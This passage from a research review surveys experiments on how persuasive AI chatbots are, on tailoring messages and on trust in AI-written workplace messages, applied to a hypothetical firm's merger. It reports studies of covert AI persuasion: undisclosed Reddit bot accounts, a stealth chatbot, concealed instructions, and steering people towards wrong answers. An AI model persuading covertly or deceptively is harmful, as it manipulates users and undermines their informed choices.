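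| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI was still more persuasive by 4.1 points.

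That lead disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. In the first experiment, a debater typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. It also made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed.

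At Brackwater, this advantage would matter more for the staff chatbot than for memos. The debaters had to write every message live, without pasting in prepared text, whereas a communications team can spend a week on a memo and include as many facts as it likes. Single political messages written by AI are about as persuasive as those written by people, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' work on model size. But a chatbot could give 1,000 employees a detailed answer within a second of their asking about the merger, which no manager could do.

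Chatbots have also become more persuasive relative to prepared campaign material. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with two of Anthropic's Claude models were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts.

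People are poor at noticing when a persuasive AI is wrong. In the debater experiments, participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of its claims were false. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, offered people bonuses for doing well in a quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at this than human partners who were also competing for bonuses. When it argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers scored worse and earned less. An employee who asks a confident chatbot about redundancy terms may well be misled in the same way.

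### From opinions to actions

An employer may care more about whether staff go along with a plan than about what they think of it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

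The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither significantly different from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

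I would not read too much into the lack of correlation.

This comparison rests on 15 and eight versions of the AI, and all eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which leaves little variation to explain. It also compares versions of the AI rather than people, so it does not show that people who changed their minds failed to sign. In a further analysis, which is more informative about individuals, opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it.

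A message from Brackwater could likewise persuade more people to volunteer for the merged department without making anyone think better of the merger, and a survey of opinions would miss this. Objecting to a plan is also an action, and none of these experiments tested whether AI can talk people out of it. The petition results suggest that researchers should measure this directly rather than infer it from opinions. However, an employee who volunteers for a new job or challenges a manager has much more at stake than someone who signs a petition.

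AI also raised more money than experienced canvassers. In the last of the debater experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, compared with 21.3% for the AI.

### How long the effects last

Much of the persuasive effect fades within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments kept between 36% and 42% of their effect after a month. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a conversation or a video raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 points, but five weeks later the gain had fallen to about 5 points. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an effect that grew over two weeks, but the experiment had only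 about 50 participants, so the increase may be due to chance.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the debater experiments again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered participants a new bonus. One conversation could therefore help an employer gain support for a vote next week, but it would do little to change what employees think next year.

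Employers can repeat their messages, but nobody knows how far repetition makes up for the fading of each message's effect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or video from partisan media can last up to a week. They calculated that an experiment able to detect whether the effects of several messages build up would need an unrealistic number of participants. Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Support for action rose among people who were well disposed towards scientific authority. It fell among the others, who found the messages increasingly tiring to read. If employees respond to management in the same way, repeated positive memos could harden opposition among those who already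 distrust management.

### What tests on isolated people leave out

Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the differences between groups measure the AI's effect. The results also hold across many issues and models. They are good evidence that a few minutes of text from an AI can change what a person thinks, at least for a while, when that person is alone with the AI.

Employees usually discuss a message with colleagues soon after reading it, and one-to-one experiments cannot measure how those conversations change its effect. A service engineer persuaded by a memo in favour of the merger may hear at lunch that the savings figure is wrong, which would weaken the effect, or may repeat the argument to five colleagues who never opened the memo, which would spread it. These experiments also cannot show whether people become more or less willing to object when they know that their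 colleagues have received the same message.

The sender in these experiments had no power over the participants, whose pay did not depend on agreeing that the UK should adopt a policy. Employees may say in an employer's survey that they agree with a message because they think it is safer, which would make the message look more persuasive than it was. They may also be more suspicious than the participants were, because they know the sender wants something from them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience knows and trusts. A respected team leader might therefore do better against the chatbot than a world champion debater.

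### Whether exposure is the real limit

Many researchers doubt that persuasive AI will change many minds in politics, because few people will choose to spend ten minutes arguing with it. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. A message that moves each of a million readers by 1 point has ten times the total effect of one that moves each of 10,000 readers by 10 points.

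Chen and colleagues divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and used adverts on Meta's platforms to try to achieve the first. One advert offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers nonetheless estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. That comparison depends heavily on their assumption that adverts have 1% of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the same calculation gives about $7 per persuaded voter for adverts, far less than for the chatbot.

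Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of the exposure argument so far, a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

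Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. Although the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the participants with the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Even among those who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the others, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Timing mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the hidden arguments had often had weeks to fade.

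The results suggest that a message has to hold people's attention as well as reach them. If Brackwater's chatbot added a sentence praising the merger to its answers about payroll, the effect would probably be small. Velez and colleagues also found that participants who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to think it biased and less willing to keep using it. Consumers can switch to another chatbot, but employees may have only one that can answer questions about their holiday allowance.

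### How far an employer can require attention

Employers seem to avoid the exposure problem, since they can email everyone, call a meeting or make a training course compulsory. They also control information on subjects that employees want to hear about. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations with the persuasive chatbot, whereas employees who fear for their jobs will ask about a merger themselves.

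Few employees, however, read internal messages in full. Suppose that 300 of Brackwater's 1,000 employees read a memo properly and that it moves them by 6 points, as a written message did in the 2025 experiments. If it has no effect on the other 700, the average shift is 1.8 points. Better wording could only increase the shift among those who read the memo, while a subject line that doubled the readership would raise the average to 3.6 points. The exposure argument therefore applies to employers' ordinary memos much as it does to political campaigns.

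Compulsory training is closer to the experiments, because the employer pays people for their time, as the researchers did. The median conversation in the debater experiments lasted 14 minutes. If all 1,000 employees had to discuss the merger with a chatbot for that long, it would take about 233 hours of working time, which is practical for an important announcement but not for every newsletter.

Even then, an employer could not count on the same results. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers screened out people who did not engage. Brackwater would have to include everyone, and many employees would type "ok" until the conversation ended. Some might resent having to argue with a chatbot about their own redundancy. None of these experiments tested people whose employer had ordered them to take part.

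Employers are most likely to get employees' attention when the employees start the conversation. Someone who asks the staff chatbot whether their job is safe will read the answer closely without being made to. But they will probably want a short, specific answer, and if it matters enough, they will check it with a colleague.

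## Experiments on tailoring a message to its reader

An employee who asks a staff chatbot about a merger mostly wants to know how it will affect them, and a tailored answer can cover that. To test whether tailoring also makes a message more persuasive, researchers have to compare the tailored message with an equally careful one written for everyone. If a tailored memo shifts a reader's opinion by 6 points, tailoring has made it more persuasive only if the general memo would have shifted her opinion by less.

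Suppose Brackwater wants a field engineer in her fifties to support its merger. It could fit the argument to her personality, for instance by stressing stability if she is cautious. It could use her demographics and write what it thinks women of her age want to hear. If she complained about long drives in the last staff survey, it could respond to that stated view. Or it could address her situation by explaining how the merger would change her territory and overtime. Researchers have tried all four approaches on topics such as politics, charity and investment, sometimes in a single written message and sometimes in a conversation.

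### The evidence before 2025

Tailored messages often outperformed generic ones before anyone used language models to write them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an analysis of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailored versions were better than untailored ones at changing readers' behaviour. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments and found that personalised adverts were generally better than generic ones at changing attitudes and intentions. However, tailoring has an advantage in health leaflets that it usually lacks in political messages, because a smoker and a non-smoker need different advice.

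Language models made it easy to write different versions of a message for different readers. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, gave ChatGPT a short instruction to write for people with a particular personality trait, political ideology or set of moral concerns. They tested 33 effects across four studies with 1,788 participants. Thirty effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, compared with the two or so expected by chance.

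Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. Some of the same researchers then tested a pop-up warning that an advert might be targeting the reader's personality, but the matched adverts kept their advantage (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025).

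This early work provides reasonable evidence that matching a message to personality has an effect, but it relied mostly on what people thought of a message or said they would do. Simchon and colleagues also compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, so some of the advantage may come from mismatching making an advert less persuasive.

### Written messages fitted to demographics

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant in one group, such as age, education and politics, and had it write a political message for that person on the spot. A second group read a message GPT-4 had written without personal data, and a third read one it had tailored to the wrong attributes. The table shows how far each kind of message moved support, in percentage points, compared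 with a control group.

| Issue | Tailored to wrong attributes | Tailored to correct attributes | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. They did significantly worse on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't help either.

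Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar result in two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on what teachers may say about politics in class. The AI messages moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and messages tailored to the reader's traits and beliefs did no better than generic ones. They estimate that they would have detected a difference of more than about 1.5 points, so tailoring could still produce a smaller gain.

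Tailoring has had slightly more success with donations. In two experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), each participant saw six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, political side and religiosity. Others were tailored to roughly the opposite person, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

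In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, they received 13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI-written posts both times, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain why tailored posts raised more only in the second experiment. The human writers changed, and the second time they wrote for people like themselves, which may have helped. The difference could also be due to chance.

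Wrong tailoring lowered persuasiveness ratings more consistently than correct tailoring raised them. In the second experiment, participants rated the AI's correctly tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive, at 4.9 out of 7, but rated its wrongly tailored posts 4.6. Ratings fell by a similar amount in the first experiment.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* describes a real advertising campaign on Meta's platforms, for which three language models wrote adverts tailored to four demographic groups. The tailored adverts did not attract significantly more engagement than untailored ones. Engagement measures attention rather than persuasion, but the result is still relevant to internal memos because most of them lack attention.

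### Conversations that draw on personal data

The best-known evidence that AI can use personal data to persuade people comes from a debate experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants whose GPT-4 opponent had these facts had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than participants whose human opponent did not have them. The same facts did not detectably help human opponents.

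That comparison changes two things, because it replaces the human with GPT-4 and adds the data. Only comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two. But in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying that they had made a calculation error and that the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. They still estimate that the data raised the odds by 49%, but the confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, so the experiment was too small to tell a large gain from none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cannot settle the matter either, because it compares AI with human persuaders.

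In a much larger test, tailoring produced a clear but tiny gain. As part of their 2025 experiments with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to show the AI the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. The other two used such answers and nine demographic and political facts, one to train the model and the other to choose between its possible replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Instructing the AI to supply facts added more than five times the average gain from tailoring.

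One reason may be that any conversation is already partly tailored. Someone who types "but who will pay for it?" gets an answer about the cost, even if the AI hasn't seen their survey answers.

An earlier set of experiments shows how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of tailoring without an untailored group for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which chatbots adapted their answers to participants' stated political preferences. When they analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment with an untailored group and found no significant difference.

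With approval from the University of Zurich's ethics committee, researchers tested tailored messages on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI-powered accounts replied to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes it. A separate model guessed each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary of the results, replies that used these guesses won the award 18% of the time, compared with 17% for AI replies based only on the user's post and 3% for ordinary human replies.

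Both kinds of AI reply addressed the user's stated opinion, so the experiment tested only whether guesses about demographics added anything. With 478 replies split between three conditions, it could not have detected a modest gain. The users had not consented, and the team planned to tell them only after the experiment ended. The team later withdrew the study from publication.

### Arguments about the reader's own situation

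Rahman and colleagues found a much larger effect when the AI explained what a choice would mean in the participant's own life. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies, discuss the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and then rank the companies again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers had picked them so that any order was defensible. GPT-5.4 used the same evidence and the same six steps with everyone to argue for an order the researchers had assigned in advance.

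For half of the participants, each of the AI's replies also had to connect the argument to a fact about their life, such as their job, income, age or household, and to reflect what they valued. For example, the AI used income to explain what was at stake and age to explain how far ahead the participant should look. This tailoring raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Some participants also talked to an AI that matched its manner to their personality, with exclamation marks and emojis for extraverts, but this made no reliable difference.

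Tailoring a message to the person's situation led people to change their rankings more, but not all of the extra changes were towards the AI's order. Rahman and colleagues measured changes in ranking on a scale from 0 to 4. Tailoring increased the average change by 0.70, but average movement towards the AI's order by only 0.50. It seems to have made some people reconsider their rankings without persuading them to agree with the AI.

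Tailoring had no significant effect on seven ratings of the AI, including how much participants trusted it, how intelligent they thought it was and whether they thought its ranking was right. Participants did notice that the AI had influenced them. Those who got the tailored arguments rated its effect on their decision at an average of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others. Brackwater could therefore miss a large effect on staff decisions if it checked a tailored chatbot by asking staff whether they liked and trusted it.

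Yazan and colleagues used the same model and found that tailoring made the model less persuasive. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city that needed flood barriers, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. For some participants, it explained those arguments with analogies from their jobs, studies or hobbies.

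Participants' confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the assistant used the analogies than when it was plain. A warm manner, with praise and emojis, reduced the fall by a similar amount. An assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither the analogies nor the warm manner had a detectable effect on what participants decided. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

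The results may differ because the two experiments tailored their messages to different kinds of personal detail. Income and age matter to someone choosing an investment, but explaining a flood barrier to a keen gardener through gardening doesn't change what the barrier costs. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the argument, because they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. At Brackwater, a memo explaining how the merger would affect someone who drives 400 miles a week would give the engineer a reason to change her mind, while one comparing the merger to pruning roses would not. This explanation is untested, and the two experiments also differed in their tasks and measures.

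### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the untailored message moved opinion by 6.2 points, correctly tailored messages by 4.8 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. Tailoring looks like wasted effort when compared with the untailored message, but a researcher who compared only the two tailored versions might think that it was promising and that a larger sample would confirm it. A comparison with human persuaders is even less useful, because it mixes the effect of tailoring with AI's general advantage.

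Researchers also disagree about how good the data have to be. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the 2024 ChatGPT studies, objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographics instead of rich psychological data, and that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the point about personalisation but called the objection to demographics "puzzling", because age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes and are the data that campaigns actually have. They added that they had not ruled out gains from better data or newer models.

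Later results don't clearly favour either side. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their AI the participant's own reasons for an opinion, which are richer than demographics, and gained less than half a point. Rahman and colleagues combined ordinary demographics with a short questionnaire about values and got a large effect on rankings. Teeny still takes a favourable view of the field, and *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion?*, a Kellogg Insight article about his work with Matz, describes the success of individualised messages as the common theme of the research. That is a fair summary of the early studies but fits the larger experiments since then less well.

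How the model uses personal data may matter more than how much it has. When Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument of each message, the summaries of tailored and generic messages were largely the same. Salvi and colleagues found little difference in style between GPT-4's debates with personal data and those without. In both studies, GPT-4 seems to have made much the same argument to everyone.

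Finally, some studies measure attitudes and others measure choices, and the two often respond differently. In charity experiments cited in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. Yazan and colleagues likewise found an effect on confidence but none on decisions. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that participants changed their rankings more often with tailoring, but their ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each company moved no further towards the AI's advice.

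The design of Rahman and colleagues' task may explain this. The three companies were about equally attractive, so a small change in how someone felt about them could reverse their ranking. Tailored arguments may therefore have their largest effects on close decisions. That would make them more useful to an employer asking staff to choose between two training dates than to one asking them to accept redundancy.

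### What an employer knows about its readers

Some of these researchers knew a participant's occupation or household income, but an employer also has each person's exact role and pay, their performance reviews and their past messages at work. Much of this is directly relevant to how a merger would affect someone, as income is to an investment. Tailoring could therefore work better at a firm than in the experiments, but it could also put readers off. A memo that alludes to a poor review might frighten or anger its reader, and employees may wonder why the firm has started mentioning their commute.

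None of the experiments described here had an employer send tailored messages to its own staff, so they do not show how large the effect would be at work. Employers have better data about their staff, but that is no reason to assume a larger effect until somebody tests it.

The experiments also answer a narrower question than the one an employer faces. Rahman et al. and Yazan et al. gave everyone the same evidence and varied only how the AI presented it. A tailored memo from Brackwater would usually contain different facts for different people. If the engineer learns from her version that the merger will end her overtime, she may well turn against it because of that information.

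Personnel records also contain mistakes, and the expected gain from tailoring is so small that a few errors could cancel it. Suppose that correct tailoring adds 0.43 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, and that wrong tailoring subtracts 3.1, as in Hackenburg and Margetts's messages. Brackwater would then do better to send everyone the same memo if it had wrong information about more than 12% of its readers. These figures come from different kinds of experiment, and a record with one outdated job title would probably do less harm than an entirely wrong profile.

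A firm could find out by running its own trial, but the size of its workforce would limit how small an effect it could detect. The following figures assume that employees' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 500 people receiving a tailored memo and 500 a generic one, Brackwater could detect a difference of about 3.5 points. To detect a gain of 0.43 points, it would need about 34,000 people in each group. About 65 in each would be enough to detect an effect on decisions as large as the one Rahman and colleagues found.

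Assigning whole teams to each version would always require more people, but it would be worthwhile because the model of private messages predicts that telling people different things can backfire on the sender once those people compare messages.

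## Experiments with AI-written messages: readers' trust and writers' opinions

In most experiments on persuasion and tailoring, the text came from a chatbot or a stranger. At a firm, a memo usually goes out under the name of someone the readers know and will deal with again. Using AI to write the memo can therefore affect what readers think of that person as well as of its proposal. A manager who works from an AI assistant's suggestions may also come to agree with them.

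### A congratulatory email from the boss

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, two researchers in business communication, asked 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States to judge an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Each participant read one of eight scenarios, according to Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*. The email came either from the participant or from their supervisor, and AI had done anything from light editing to writing most of the text from a short instruction. The table shows how many participants agreed with three statements about a supervisor's email. The figures on sincerity and professionalism come from the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

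| Statement | Light AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is the author | 93% | 25% (when participants did not see the instruction) |
| The supervisor is sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| The message is professional | 95% | 69–73% |

Some participants called heavy users of AI "lazy" or "dishonest". But they did not rate the heavily AI-written emails as less effective, and most were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for this kind of message.

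Participants were more lenient about their own use of AI. When they imagined sending the email themselves, they gave similar ratings whether AI had helped a little or a lot. Cardon suggests that people assume they would review their own email and make it sound like them, but that their manager wouldn't. Managers at Brackwater would probably underestimate how poorly their teams view a heavily AI-written email.

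The researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited, according to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, so the results measure how people react when they know that a supervisor used AI. The University of Florida article concludes that employees can often detect AI-generated text, but the experiment cannot show this because the researchers had already marked that text for participants. Cardon himself says that participants in earlier research struggled to tell AI's writing from a person's.

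A congratulatory email is also a hard test for AI, since its main purpose is to show that the boss cares. In *Using AI for internal communications?*, Coman told HR Reporter that readers accept more AI help with messages they see as purely informative. *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, an earlier experiment by Coman and Cardon with 887 working adults, found that professionals generally viewed AI-generated messages favourably, whether or not the researchers disclosed their source. Brackwater's chief executive would probably lose little trust by using AI to announce the merger date, but could lose a lot by using it to thank the 40 people who are leaving.

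### Answers from an imitation chief executive

Employees at real firms seldom see AI-written text marked as such. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) examined what happens when they have to guess. The researchers trained an AI on the past communications of a technology firm's chief executive, and put ten questions to both the executive and the AI. The questions came from a session in which new recruits could ask the executive anything, according to the blog post *How Would We Feel If The CEO ... Was Really A Bot?* The researchers invited all 800 employees to say who had written each answer, and 105 took part.

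Employees correctly identified whether the executive or the AI had written an answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 61% of the executive's answers and 57% of the AI's. At those rates, if an employee sees equal numbers of each, the executive will have written about four in ten of the answers they attribute to the AI.

Employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed AI had written it, whether or not it had. That result alone does not show that the belief lowered the rating, because employees may have disliked an answer first and then assumed AI wrote it. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with a general audience, using public statements by chief executives and AI imitations of them. Participants rated answers labelled as AI-written as less helpful, even when a chief executive had written them.

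A leader who introduces an executive replica may therefore lose some credibility in messages they write themselves. An older experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles also suggests this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recounts that Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Most workplaces now have such a mixture, since some managers use AI and others don't. Cardon expects readers to become more suspicious of all written messages as AI's writing gets harder to recognise.

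### What it costs to disclose AI use

Telling employees when AI has helped write a message could save them from guessing, but it could also reduce their trust in the sender. In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people who disclosed their use of AI were less trusted every time. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

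Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had checked it, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI, so a manager who keeps quiet about it avoids losing trust only as long as nobody finds out.

The proofreading result seems to contradict Cardon's remark that there is "almost no penalty" for a little editing, perhaps because the two teams made different comparisons. Cardon and Coman compared light help with heavy help, whereas Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed AI use with people who said nothing. An email lightly edited by AI could somewhat reduce trust in a manager and still seem harmless compared with one that AI wrote almost entirely.

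Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and were shown a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Some saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those who saw that ChatGPT had been used and 2.81 among the rest. Those who knew about ChatGPT also thought the director was less authentic and less committed to the job, and that the director's way of working was less typical.

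Schilke and Reimann argue that people first sense something unusual, which prompts them to question the director's commitment and sincerity. They randomised only the disclosure, so their evidence for that order is correlations between participants' answers. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes normal in office work. It may also differ between firms, because the participants were judging a stranger. Employees might forgive a manager they have trusted for ten years, or feel more let down.

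How much a disclosure says about the use of AI may also affect readers' trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, tested disclosures with different amounts of detail, and not all of them lowered trust.

### Why an AI label lowers trust but seldom persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes a message less convincing, as it presumably would if readers trust a sender less for using AI. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

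The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. They were 1.04 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label, and it did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

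Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found much the same for conversations. Their 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. Few participants could have learned anything from the label, because at least 98% in every group knew that they were talking to a chatbot.

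A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which covered the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its aim. For them, the shift was only 6.3 points. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The researchers disclosed all three things at once, so learning about the concealment may have reduced the shift as much as learning the aim did.

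Employees usually know that management favours its own plans, so disclosing this at the top of a memo might change little. They might react quite differently if they learned that the firm had told the chatbot they use for questions about sick pay to persuade them to support a merger.

These results are compatible with Schilke and Reimann's, because a reader can distrust a sender and still agree with the message. A reader can weigh a reason without knowing who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages stayed persuasive because they relied on evidence and logic, which people find credible from any source. With praise, a reader has little to judge except the sender's sincerity.

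An experiment on fiction suggests that readers judge the quality of a text separately from the effort behind it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story with a human author, an AI author or no author named. The label had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable participants found the story, but they thought stories with a human label had taken far longer to write. The time spent writing may matter much more to readers when the text is a thank-you message from their boss.

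*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and influence in an experiment where 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

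This is good evidence that trust can fall without a matching fall in influence, but it does not show that influence stayed exactly the same. The warnings lowered trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations. Their estimated effect on people's belief that they were in the right was a reduction of 0.08 or 0.09, but the confidence intervals extend to about 0.20, so a small protective effect is still possible.

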